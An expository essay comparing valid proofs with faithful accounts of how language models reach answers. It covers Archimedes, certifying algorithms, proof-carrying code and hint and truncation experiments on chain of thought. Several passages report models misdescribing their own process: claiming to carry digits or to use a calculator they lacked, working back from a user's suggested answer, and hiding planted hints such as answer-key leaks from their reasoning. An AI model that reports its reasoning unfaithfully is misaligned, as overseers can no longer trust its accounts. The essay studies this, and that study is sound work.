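# Valid proofs and faithful accounts of how a language model reached its answer

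## Validity and faithfulness are different properties

A proof is valid if every step follows by the rules from the stated premises. An account of how someone or something reached an answer is faithful if it names the factors that caused the answer and explains how they acted. One text can be both, but a mathematician can find a result one way and prove it another, and so can a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. The distinction matters more in practice now that language models write proofs that other programs check line by line. A successful check shows that the conclusion follows, but the model may still have recalled the answer, guessed it or computed it by a different route, and built the proof afterwards.

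### Archimedes and the parabola

The same gap appears in Greek geometry. A straight line that cuts a parabola encloses a region called a parabolic segment, whose area is 4/3 that of the triangle with the same base and height. In *The Method*, a letter to the scholar Eratosthenes, Archimedes explains that he found this by imagining that he was weighing the segment.

He first drew a larger triangle around the segment, with sides along the segment's base, the tangent at one end of the base, and a line through the other end parallel to the parabola's axis. This triangle has four times the area of the inscribed one. He then imagined a balance beam across the figure and cut both the segment and the large triangle into parallel slices. The geometry of the parabola fixes the ratio between matching slices so that the segment's slice, moved to the far end of the beam, balances the triangle's slice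 left in place. If this holds for every slice, the whole segment hung at the far end balances the whole large triangle left in place. The large triangle's centre of gravity is one third as far from the pivot as the end of the beam, so the large triangle must weigh three times as much as the segment. If S is the area of the segment and T is the area of the inscribed triangle, then 4T = 3S, so S = 4T/3.

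Archimedes did not count the mechanical method as a proof, and told Eratosthenes that it "does not furnish demonstration". The method treats an area as if it consisted of lines, which have no width. His geometric proof does not use a lever. It fills the segment with triangles, first one of area T, then two with a total area of T/4, then four with a total of T/16, and so on, and shows that the segment's area can be neither more nor less than 4T/3.

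The geometric proof does not describe how Archimedes discovered the theorem. In *Quadrature of the parabola*, he tells his correspondent Dositheus that he discovered it by mechanics, and he sets out a mechanical argument before the geometric one. He reveals less in his other treatises. Heath, in *Archimedes*, remarks that their finished proofs don't show the reader how the steps occurred to him, and sees much truth in the mathematician John Wallis's complaint that Archimedes seemed to have hidden his route to the results on purpose. *The Method* was discovered only in 1906, when the scholar J. L. Heiberg found it in Constantinople under the text of a prayer book. The proofs had been valid all along, but readers could not have learned from them that Archimedes had used the lever.

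Philosophers of science distinguish between discovering a result and justifying it, or showing that it holds. Sometimes different people do these things. Archimedes credits Democritus with first stating that a cone has one third the volume of the cylinder around it, and Eudoxus with proving it. He also observes that a proof is easier to find if you already know something about what to look for. Working towards a known answer is therefore ordinary mathematical practice, and it becomes misleading only when someone takes the proof for a record of how the answer was found.

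### How a language model produces text

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the sequence so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding program picks a token, adds it to the end, and runs the computation again on the longer sequence. Each run passes the input through many layers of arithmetic, and the numbers these layers produce are the model's activations.

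A language model can use more than one route to an answer in a single run. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the activations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", its activations represent Texas as an intermediate step, although the word never appears in the text. They also contain a shortcut that leads directly from Dallas to Austin. Both routes contribute to the one-word answer, but a reader can't identify either from the answer alone.

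Chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. Every token the model writes becomes part of its input, so it can write an intermediate result and use it in a later run. The text is then part of the computation. But the mechanism doesn't guarantee this, because the activations may settle the answer before the model writes any reasoning, in which case the chain is post-hoc reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) grant that a hard problem can make the written steps necessary, but they warn that a model might use the chain to work out its answer on one prompt and not on another.

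There is also reason to expect a model's explanation of its arithmetic to differ from the method it used. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that a model learns to explain mathematics by imitating explanations people wrote, but has to learn to do sums in its activations without examples of how to do so. Nothing in this training would make the explanation match the method.

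### What Lean checks

Lean is a proof assistant, which combines a formal language for mathematics with software that checks proofs written in it. The user states a theorem and supplies a proof, and a small trusted program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows by Lean's rules. Unlike ordinary mathematical prose, an accepted proof leaves no gaps for the reader to fill.

The theorem 36 + 59 = 95 is a small example. Its Lean proof can be the single word "rfl", short for reflexivity, which has the kernel compute both sides and confirm that they agree. A model could have added the digits, remembered the sum or picked 95 at random before writing that word. The kernel accepts the proof in each case because it receives only the finished text.

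### What makes an account faithful

The usual definition of faithfulness comes from Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) states it as the alignment between an explanation and the model's true reasoning process. Barez and colleagues define it more exactly, calling an explanation faithful if it names everything that played an important part in causing the model's decision and gets right how those causes worked together. A correct but simplified causal account is enough, so the explanation need not list every multiplication.

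They break the definition into four conditions, which are easiest to see in one of their examples. A model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. It writes that the third side is 13 cm by the Pythagorean theorem, adds the sides and answers 30 cm.

- Causal relevance: the stated steps make a difference. If someone replaces "the third side is 13 cm" with its denial and the model still answers 30, the step was idle.
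- Causal dependence: the conclusion comes from the stated reasoning. Suppose the prompt contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", and the model goes through its usual steps but ends with 32, never mentioning the line. The planted line decided the answer, and the Pythagorean theorem did not.
- Completeness: the account discloses every critical cause. The silence about the planted line breaks this condition too.
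- Soundness: the reasoning meets the normal standards of correct reasoning, such as logic.

Barez and colleagues call the last condition, soundness, "not a strict requirement", because a model can itself reason incorrectly, but a few sentences later they call the four conditions "jointly necessary". These claims contradict each other if they are about the same notion. Perhaps they mean that soundness is necessary for a more ambitious kind of explanation, one that shows the model reasoning well in terms a person can follow. Their summary definition does not mention soundness. From here on, "faithful" therefore means meeting the first three conditions, and soundness counts towards validity. If faithfulness required soundness, an accurate account of a model's faulty reasoning would be unfaithful.

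People argue most about the completeness condition. Zaman and Srivastava, whose title is a reply to an earlier version of the paper by Barez and colleagues, object that leaving something out is different from misdescribing it. A model computes along many parallel paths, and linear prose can't include all of them. Suppose a prompt mentions that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A, and the model switches to A without mentioning the professor. Part of the professor's influence may still have passed through the written steps, so it would be wrong to assume they had no effect on the answer.

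That is a fair point about the steps, but omitting what changed the answer is different from omitting a detail. A reader who sees only the steps will wrongly expect the model to answer A even without the professor. Such a chain can be a useful, partly true account without being faithful.

### The four combinations

Once soundness is out of the definition, an argument can be valid or invalid whether or not it is a faithful account.

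| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | Claude 3.5 Haiku finds the square root of 0.64 by way of the square root of 64, as it writes. | Claude 3.5 Haiku explains 36 + 59 = 95 by "carrying the 1", which is not how it got 95. |
| **Invalid** | A model writes that it chose A only because a professor favours A, and this is true. | Claude 3.5 Haiku presents 0.8 as the result of a cosine calculation, having worked back to it from the user's suggested answer. |

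Three of these cases come from Lindsey and colleagues. In the addition case, the activations follow two paths at once, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other fixing its last digit, and the model combines them. But the model describes the schoolbook method, which is a valid derivation of 95. In the cosine case, the user claims to have found a final answer of 4. The model's next step will be to multiply by 5, so it writes down 0.8, the intermediate value needed to reach 4. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's reasoning changed to reach the new one. The same change did not affect the square root, which the model got right every time.

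The remaining cell, bottom left, is an invented case built on the professor hint. A professor's opinion does not prove the answer, so the argument is bad, but the model's report that it relied on that opinion is true. That report may be more useful to someone deciding how far to trust the model than a valid argument the model did not use, because it shows that the answer rests on hearsay.

These examples show that the combinations occur but provide little evidence of how common they are. Lindsey and colleagues traced the activations through a more readable approximation of the model. They got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose to present cases where the method worked. Measuring how often each combination occurs requires experiments on many prompts.

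A Lean proof belongs in the right-hand column only if someone presents it or reads it as a description of what the model did, because the proof itself doesn't describe any process.

### System, transcript and network

It also matters what an account describes. Besides a neural network, an AI product often contains other parts, such as a search program, a calculator, more copies of the model or a proof checker. A system-level account is true or false of this whole pipeline. In a version of the cosine problem without a hint, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator. Lindsey and colleagues point out that it had none, so anyone who knew which tools were connected could have caught the falsehood without examining the model's activations. If one program in a pipeline guesses the answer and another proves it, they divide the work as Democritus and Eudoxus did, and the logs would record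 which program did what.

The transcript level concerns the text the model wrote. A model may try small cases for several pages, notice a pattern, and only then look for an argument. If the final write-up presents the argument as the way the model found the result, a reader with the full transcript can see that this is untrue. The network level concerns what the activations did. The claim "I carried the 1" is false at this level, and neither logs nor the transcript would expose it, because the model used no tool and wrote nothing earlier that contradicts it. Conversely, a company can describe its pipeline correctly without knowing how the network inside it picked a particular step.

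### Answers, proofs and translations

In the tasks so far, the model mostly had to produce an answer, such as a number or a letter, along with its reasoning. For these tasks, we can ask whether the answer came from the reasoning or was there first. A request to prove a given theorem already contains the conclusion, so the model has it from the start, as Archimedes did when he set out to prove 4/3 by geometry. Since the conclusion always comes first in such tasks, we should ask how the model found the proof. It may have recalled one from its training data, adapted the proof of a similar theorem, generated thousands of attempts until the checker accepted one, or worked the argument out in the order it appears on the page. All four methods can produce the same Lean file. Many problems combine both kinds of task, such as finding all whole numbers with some property and proving that there are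 no others.

Before Lean can check a proof, someone has to translate the problem from ordinary language into Lean, and some papers call that translation "faithful" if it keeps the problem's meaning. "Accurate formalization" is a clearer name, because it avoids confusion with the sense of "faithful" above. In Lean's natural numbers, which have no negatives, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a careless translation of a statement about differences can produce a different statement, sometimes a much easier one. The kernel will still accept a valid proof of that wrong statement. Someone who understands both the original problem and its Lean version can check the formalization by comparing the two texts. Whether an account is faithful depends instead on how well it matches the process that led to the answer, which the Lean file doesn't record.

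## What a certificate proves in computer science

Computer scientists dealt with a similar problem long before language models wrote proofs. Someone who runs a complicated program usually can't tell whether a bug has made the answer wrong. To address this, the program can output a certificate, or witness, which is extra data that a much simpler program, the checker, uses to confirm the answer. A successful check establishes that the answer is correct, but not how the program found it.

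### Certifying algorithms

A certifying algorithm returns a certificate with every answer. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, know of more than a hundred such algorithms and set out a general theory of them. Write x for the input, y for the output and w for the witness. The checker evaluates a witness predicate W(x, y, w), a condition that is either true or false of the three together. The predicate must have this property:

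W(x, y, w) ⇒ y is a correct output for x

If the checker accepts, the answer y is correct. If it rejects, the user knows only that the program made a mistake somewhere, because y may be correct even if the certificate w is faulty.

McConnell and colleagues add two requirements that they deliberately leave informal. It must be trivial to work out whether W(x, y, w) holds, and the implication above must have a simple proof. The user then has to understand why a witness proves the answer, but not why a witness always exists or how the program finds one, which can be hard to understand. The checker can also be far shorter than the program. In LEDA, a library of algorithms that Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher built, one module for matching problems on graphs has 280 lines of code and its checker has 26.

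### Two worked examples

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by lines, called edges. It is bipartite if you can colour every vertex red or blue so that each edge joins a red vertex to a blue one. An ordinary program that tests whether a graph is bipartite answers only yes or no. A certifying program backs up a yes with such a colouring, and a no with an odd cycle, a closed loop with an odd number of edges. Colours have to alternate around a loop, so an odd loop would need its starting vertex to be both red and blue.

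The same procedure can find either witness. The program colours one vertex red, gives its uncoloured neighbours the other colour, and carries on outwards, recording which vertex it reached each new one from. Suppose five vertices A, B, C, D and E are joined in a ring. The program colours A red, B and E blue, then C red (from B) and D red (from E). But an edge joins C to D, and both are red. Tracing back from C gives the path C–B–A, and tracing back from D gives D–E–A. Together with the edge between C and D, these paths make a loop of five edges. The checker confirms, without needing the colours, that the edges exist, form a closed loop and are odd in number. A program that tried every possible loop in turn could have returned the same five edges.

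The second example is more than two thousand years old. Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeated division. For 252 and 198 the remainders are 54, 36, 18 and 0, so the answer is 18. An extended version also keeps track of how each remainder arises from the two starting numbers. It returns 4 and −5 as a witness, because

4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18.

The checker confirms this equation and that 18 is a common divisor of 252 and 198. The equation shows that no common divisor is larger, since any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide the left-hand side, and therefore 18.

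The checker would also accept the pair −7 and 9, because −7 × 252 + 9 × 198 is also 18. The standard algorithm doesn't produce that pair, so an experienced reader might suspect that it came from somewhere else, but the checker doesn't test where a pair came from.

### A certificate built after the answer

The history of LEDA includes a certificate that plainly came after the answer. A graph is planar if it can be drawn on paper without any edges crossing. LEDA had included a test for this since 1991. In 1993 a researcher sent Mehlhorn and Näher a graph that the program had classified as non-planar, along with a drawing of it with no crossing edges. It took them some days to find the bug, and they decided that a program should justify its answers in a form that users can easily check.

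For planar graphs, the program already produced a drawing or an equivalent description. For non-planar graphs, Mehlhorn and Näher used a theorem of Kazimierz Kuratowski, which says that every such graph contains a copy of one of two small graphs, possibly with extra vertices along its edges. One has five vertices, all joined to one another, and the other has two groups of three vertices, with each vertex joined to all those in the other group. Fast methods for finding these copies existed, but they looked too complicated to implement, so Mehlhorn and Näher used a simple loop. It goes through the edges one at a time and deletes an edge if the graph stays non-planar without it. The remaining edges form a copy of one of Kuratowski's two graphs.

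In this version, the planarity test determines the answer and the loop then constructs the evidence, as in post-hoc reasoning. The certificate is valid, but it doesn't describe how the test reached its answer. Mehlhorn and Näher later replaced the loop with a faster algorithm of their own. Both methods produce the same kind of subgraph, so the same checker works for both.

### Making any program certifying

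A complete and true record of a computation can be a poor certificate. McConnell and colleagues consider using such a record and reject it. Suppose a complicated program P turns x into y, and w lists every step. A checker can easily confirm that w shows P running on x and ending with y. But if P has a bug, w could be a faithful record of how P reached a wrong answer. The user therefore can't conclude that y is correct without a proof that P is correct, and the reason for using certificates was to avoid such proofs.

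Adding the missing proof leads to a general theorem about deterministic programs, which always take the same steps on the same input. Its first case covers programs meant to handle every input. If someone has a formal proof that such a program P always halts with a correct output, a new program can run P on an input x and return the output y with a witness in three parts: the text of P, the formal proof, and the record of the run. The checker verifies the proof, replays the run and confirms that it ends in y. The new program takes at most a constant factor more time and working memory than P.

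The main difficulty is the formal proof. McConnell and colleagues admit that the construction is impractical, because people mostly want certificates when a proof of the whole program is out of reach. They had set out to prove that some programs can't become certifying without losing efficiency, but their theorem shows the opposite. The result is encouraging because it means that a search for an efficient certifying algorithm is never hopeless in principle.

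The result is weaker for programs that only have to work on some inputs. Binary search, for instance, looks up a number in a list by repeatedly halving the list, and it only has to work if the list is in order. For such programs, the witness shows that either the input is invalid or the output is correct, but not which. The new program may also run forever on an invalid input, and this is sometimes unavoidable. One example is the task of reporting the output of a given program on a given input, with a promise that the program eventually stops. Simulating the program is enough if the promise holds. But an algorithm that always halted with either the correct output or a proof that the program never stops would in effect solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

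Even the three-part witness doesn't establish how its producer first got the answer. A producer that already had y could run P afterwards to obtain the record. The checker confirms that P leads from x to y, which is true whether the producer first got y by running P or in some other way.

### Proof-carrying code

In the examples so far, the certificate shows that one output is correct. George Necula and Peter Lee applied the idea to whole programs in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996). An operating system's kernel (unrelated to Lean's kernel) is its core, which has access to all of the machine's memory. Some applications would run faster if they could place their own code in the kernel, but faulty or malicious code there could damage everything else. Necula and Lee's solution is proof-carrying code, in which the supplier, or code producer, sends machine code together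 with a formal proof that the code is safe. It works in four steps.

1. Safety policy. The designer of the kernel publishes a definition of safe behaviour. It includes a precondition, which describes the state of the machine when the kernel starts the code, the rules of logic that proofs may use, and a procedure for turning any piece of code into a logical statement.
2. Verification condition. This is the statement that the procedure produces. The procedure works backwards from the last instruction to the first and collects what has to be true for the code to be safe. An instruction that reads from an address adds the condition that the address is safe to read, and a branch adds conditions for both paths.
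3. Proof. The producer proves the verification condition and attaches the proof to the code.
4. Validation. The kernel computes the verification condition again from the code it has received, and checks that the attached proof is a proof of exactly that statement. If so, it can run the code as often as it likes without any further safety checks.

One of Necula and Lee's examples concerns a table entry made up of two words of memory, a tag and a piece of data. Under the policy, the producer's code may read both words but may change the data only if the tag isn't zero. The code has seven instructions and adds 1 to the data if this is allowed. Its verification condition amounts to the claim that whenever the precondition holds, both words are readable, and if the tag isn't zero, the data word is writable. The code loads the data and adds 1 to it in a register before it tests the tag, which suits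 the timing of the processor. This order breaks no rule, though it may look suspicious to a reader, because the code writes the result back to memory only after the test. The proof took 1.4 milliseconds to check.

Necula and Lee's main experiment used packet filters, small programs that check every packet of data arriving from a network and decide whether an application should receive it. The safety policy let a filter read the packet and a small area of scratch memory, but write only to the scratch memory. It also required all branches to go forwards, so that a filter couldn't loop forever, and barred filters from using certain registers. They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language, a readable form of machine code. The sizes below include the proof.

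| Filter | Packets it accepts | Instructions | Size in bytes | Checking time in microseconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 780 |
| 2 | IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1,070 |
| 3 | IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2,350 |
| 4 | TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 | 1,710 |

Checking a filter took between about 0.8 and 2.4 milliseconds on a 175-megahertz processor, and the kernel had to do it only once for each filter. The usual approach at the time was to interpret a filter and check every memory access as it happened, which made filters about ten times slower. After 1,200 packets, filter 4 had saved as much time as checking it had taken. That was little more than a second of traffic on the busy university network that supplied the test data.

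Finding each proof took about 5 to 10 seconds, much longer than checking it. Necula and Lee used their own theorem prover, which they called a toy. When it got stuck, a person had to add another fact about arithmetic. Loops were harder still. For a 39-instruction checksum routine, they had to write by hand a statement that stays true each time round the loop. The checker, about five pages of C code, stayed the same however hard a proof was to find.

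### Why the producer doesn't matter

Validation uses only the policy, the code and the proof. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* explains that both sides compute the verification condition. The producer needs it to prove it, and the consumer computes it again to make sure that the proof is about the code that arrived. The consumer has to trust its own checker and policy, but it doesn't have to trust the programmer, the compiler or the theorem prover, or even know which ones the producer used.

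Checking the proof also protects against tampering. If someone changes the code in transit, its verification condition will usually change too, and the old proof will no longer match it. Occasionally the proof remains valid, but then the altered code is also safe. Certifying algorithms have the same advantage. As McConnell and colleagues point out, if a program has been attacked but its output still passes the check, the result is correct and the user has no reason to worry about the attack.

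A digital signature shows who supplied a program, but as Necula and Lee note, someone can sign an unsafe program as easily as a safe one. A safety proof shows that the program is safe whoever supplied it, though it doesn't identify the supplier.

The guarantee covers only what the policy requires. The packet-filter policy put no condition on a filter's final result, so a filter that rejected every packet would have passed. It also put no condition on where the code came from. A person, a compiler or a random search could have produced the same 28 instructions. This matters now that some researchers describe chains of thought as proof-carrying.

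### Three ways to factor 8,051

Factoring 8,051 shows how different methods can end in the same certificate. Pomerance (1996), in *A Tale of Two Sieves*, recalls having five minutes to do it in a school mathematics contest around 1960. He was sure he could try all the possible divisors up to the square root, about 90, but he suspected there was a clever way. He spent a couple of minutes looking for it, started dividing too late and missed the problem.

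Dividing by the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) fails 22 times and then succeeds on the 23rd try, with 83. The clever way is a method of Fermat's, which looks for a square that exceeds the number by another square. The first square above 8,051 is 90² = 8,100, and the difference is 49, or 7². So the method succeeds at once:

8,051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97.

Someone who has read Pomerance's article can also remember the factors without searching for them. In each case the certificate is the answer itself, the pair 83 and 97, and the checker multiplies them. Pomerance remarks that if a method gives d as a factor of n, anyone can easily check this, so people who factor large numbers can manage quite well without a theorem that their method works in general.

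Asking for a longer solution doesn't reveal the method either. Any product of two odd numbers is a difference of squares, by the identity

ab = ((a + b)/2)² − ((a − b)/2)².

A contestant who found the factors 83 and 97 by trial division could use this identity to get 90 and 7, then hand in Fermat's elegant solution. Every line would be true, but the solution would be a false account of how the contestant found the factors, much like Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it had carried the 1.

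### Why checking can't identify the process

The same point holds for certificates in general. Suppose two producers, A and B, receive the same input x and emit the same output y and witness w, but only A used Fermat's method. A checker whose verdict depends only on x, y and w must give both the same verdict. If we take acceptance as a sign that the producer used Fermat's method and rejection as a sign that it did not, we will be wrong about B if the checker accepts and wrong about A if it rejects.

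The argument assumes nothing about the checker except what information it receives. It therefore applies to Lean's kernel, to a checker that uses random numbers (which is equally likely to accept A's certificate and B's), and to a human referee who sees only the finished text. It also applies to a certificate that includes a description of the method, since B can write "I used Fermat's method" as easily as A can.

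The difficulty remains even when the checker can ask questions. *iSMC* (2026) presents a model checker, a program that tests whether a system's design meets its specification. It certifies its results through an exchange between a prover and a verifier. The original claims can be too large to check directly, so the verifier's challenges replace them round by round with simpler claims, until the ones left are easy to check. The verdict depends on the whole exchange, so the verifier can't distinguish between two provers that would give the same replies.

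The argument requires A and B to produce the same output. Producers often don't, and the certificate may then contain clues to how it was produced, like the unusual pair −7 and 9 in the divisor example. A reader who sees the certificate, and not just the verdict, can use such clues, although a producer can also imitate them.

To tell apart producers that give identical certificates, we need information from outside the certificate, such as timings, logs, internal states or behaviour on other inputs. For example, we could change the input from 8,051 to 8,049, which is 3 × 2,683. Trial division now succeeds on its second try. Fermat's method needs 1,254 tries, because the factors are far apart and the first square that works is 1,343². Someone who had only memorised the factors of 8,051 would have no answer. The new input distinguishes the three producers, which checking 83 × 97 could not do.

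### How far acceptance should change a belief

Even if acceptance can't settle whether an account is faithful, it might still be evidence. How strong this evidence is follows from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities. In terms of odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, the rule is:

odds after acceptance = odds before × (acceptance rate of faithful proofs ÷ acceptance rate of unfaithful proofs)

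Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs and presents each as an account of how it reached its answer. Suppose 600 of these accounts are faithful and 400 are not. The figures here and in the table are invented.

| Invented case | Faithful proofs accepted | Unfaithful proofs accepted | Ratio of rates | Faithful share of accepted proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds pass equally often | 540 of 600 (90%) | 360 of 400 (90%) | 1 | 60% |
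| Unfaithful proofs fail more often | 540 of 600 (90%) | 180 of 400 (45%) | 2 | 75% |
| Faithful proofs fail more often | 360 of 600 (60%) | 360 of 400 (90%) | 2/3 | 50% |

In the first case, acceptance has no effect on the odds, although the checker has removed 100 bad proofs. The second case could arise if the model often guesses and then can't find a valid argument for its guess. Acceptance then raises the odds from 1.5 to 3. The third case is less obvious but quite possible, because a model that works a problem out in writing may leave its mistakes in the text, while a model that has recalled the right answer can write a proof without errors. Acceptance would then be evidence against faithfulness.

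Repeated attempts weaken the evidence further. In the second case, the system could instead try up to five times on each problem and keep the first proof that passes. If the attempts are independent and the model doesn't change its method, nearly all the faithful accounts eventually pass, and so do about 95% of the unfaithful ones. The ratio of the two pass rates falls from 2 to about 1.05, and the faithful share of accepted proofs drops from 75% to about 61%.

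A single acceptance from a sound checker establishes that a proof is correct, because a sound checker never accepts an invalid one. An unreliable checker can also give strong evidence of correctness. McConnell and colleagues allow for randomised checkers that give the wrong verdict up to a quarter of the time. One acceptance from such a checker multiplies the odds that the proof is valid by at least 3, and ten independent acceptances multiply them by at least 3¹⁰, or 59,049. But a valid proof can still misdescribe how the model got its answer, and running the checker ten times would not reveal this.

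### Answers, artefacts and producers

What a proof can establish depends on its subject. The multiplication 83 × 97 = 8,051 is about an answer. The proof attached to a packet filter is about an artefact, the filter's code, and covers every packet the filter will ever receive. A proof could also be about a producer, the particular process that led to an answer.

A recent case from cryptography shows why it helps to keep these subjects apart. The standard library of the programming language Go uses an extended Euclidean algorithm to make encryption keys. Comments in the code cited a machine-checked proof for BoringSSL, Google's cryptographic library, to justify it, and the Go version was supposed to be a direct port of BoringSSL's. In *GCD*, Arquint (2026) found two differences between the two versions, each of which breaks the proof. The programmer who wrote the code and three reviewers had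 missed both.

One difference is how the program adjusts its coefficients. It maintains two equations like the one for 252 and 198 above. BoringSSL reduces the two coefficients of an equation together, but the Go code could reduce one without the other, so one of the equations could become false during the run. Arquint still proved that the code returns correct results. The equation fails only after the program has found the greatest common divisor, and the incorrect coefficients never affect the output. The Go code also accepted a wider range of inputs, and Arquint extended the proof to cover them.

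So the answers were right and the code was correct, but the description of the code as a direct port was false. Before the new proof existed, a check on the answers already gave users some protection. The part of the library that makes keys tests the number it receives from the algorithm, and would have reported an error if that number had been wrong. This check didn't depend on the code's origin, so it could not have revealed that the code wasn't a direct port. Arquint discovered the differences by trying and failing to prove the code itself correct.

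A proof about code can be a proof about the producer if that code produced the answer. McConnell and colleagues give sorting as an example. It is easy to check that a sorted list is in order, but harder to check that it contains the same items as the original. Instead, we can inspect the program. If it only moves items by swapping two at a time, it can't lose or add any. This argument is about how the program works, so it applies to a particular list only if that program sorted it.

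A proof about how a language model reached an answer has to be about the model's own computation. A Lean proof that 36 + 59 = 95 is about numbers, so it doesn't show how a model reached 95. Cryptographic proofs of execution come closer because they concern a run of a stated program. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) applies them to the type of neural network that language models use. But these proofs may leave out the step we want to know about. *A Proof-Producing Compiler for Blockchain Applications* (2025) describes a program that checks that x is a perfect square by confirming that x = y × y, where y is a number the prover keeps secret. The certificate shows that the program has a successful run, and therefore that a suitable y exists, but the prover may have calculated y, guessed it, or chosen it first and squared it to get x.

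## Experiments that change the prompt or the written reasoning

Two systems that produce identical certificates may still behave differently when their input changes. Researchers use this to test written reasoning in two ways. Some plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Others truncate, corrupt or remove the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. Both are black-box designs, because the researchers control the model's input and read its output but don't examine its activations.

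### Planting a hint

Miles Turpin and colleagues made the hint design well known in 2023. As Barez and colleagues describe it, Turpin's team arranged multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The models' explanations never mentioned the position and instead gave detailed reasons for whichever option the model had picked.

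Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) repeated the test on two reasoning models, trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Some of their hints were neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. Others were meant to be more worrying, such as a message that the model has gained unauthorised access to the system and can see the answer. Some hints pointed to the right option and some to a wrong one. When a hint had affected the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for DeepSeek-R1. The chains that omitted hints were longer on average, so the models did not leave them out to save space.

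Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. Young counted a hint as influential if the model's answer changed to that option. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. It did so in 69.7% of the influenced cases overall, with a range from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The size of a model had little to do with its rate. The type of hint mattered more:

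| Hint | What the prompt claims | Influenced answers | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this option is correct | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags attached to the question list this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader hacking | The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
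| Unethical information | This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The sixth hint moved the wrong option to the top of the list. Young left it out of these figures because it rarely worked and added no text that could be mentioned in the reasoning.

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time in this study, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests three reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the model may have been updated, and the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments. When Young rescored the same cases with keyword rules and a panel of three other models, the overall rate rose to 82.6%, and Qwen3.5-27B moved from seventh place to first. An acknowledgment rate therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model, and can't be treated as a fixed property of the model.

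Young also compared the chain of thought with the shorter answer that reasoning models write for the user afterwards. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Someone who reads only the answer can therefore miss an influence that is mentioned in the chain of thought.

### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

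A hint test concerns one factor that the researchers chose. It doesn't show whether the rest of the reasoning had any effect on the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), tested this by interfering with the text itself. Suppose a model writes that 5! = 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5, that this product is 120, and that the answer is therefore 120. They made four kinds of change:

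- Early answering: cut the text off after the first line and ask for the answer at once.
- Adding mistakes: change the product to 100, and let the model continue from there.
- Paraphrasing: reword the beginning, and let the model continue.
- Filler tokens: replace all the reasoning with rows of dots.

If a model gives the same answer however early its written reasoning is cut off, the reasoning was probably post-hoc. The results varied widely across eight sets of multiple-choice questions. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the written reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time and raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. On three sets of school science questions, it changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On the easiest of these, the model was right 96% of the time with or without the reasoning, so it had little need for it.

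One AQuA problem shows how closely a model can follow its written reasoning. In an invented population, 30% of people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. When Lanham and colleagues changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead.

Replacing the reasoning with dots did not improve accuracy over giving no reasoning, so the extra computation that longer text allows does not by itself explain the benefit of reasoning. Paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original, which is evidence against hidden information being encoded in the exact wording. On most tasks, larger and more capable models relied less on their written reasoning.

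Newer reasoning models write much longer drafts, in which they try several approaches and revisit their steps. In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) inserted false steps into such drafts for six models. Some false steps restated the answer options with their letters shifted, so that A became B and B became C. A model passed if it pointed out the mistake and kept its answer, or followed the step and changed its answer to match. Average pass rates ranged from about 46% to 58% on difficult science questions and from about 49% to 68% on a set of factual questions. Models usually did better when the false step looked like a second thought than when it looked like ordinary progress. They sometimes ignored steps of the latter kind. Xiong and colleagues also altered the drafts' conclusions and found that models often reasoned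 further while writing the final answer and departed from the draft's conclusion.

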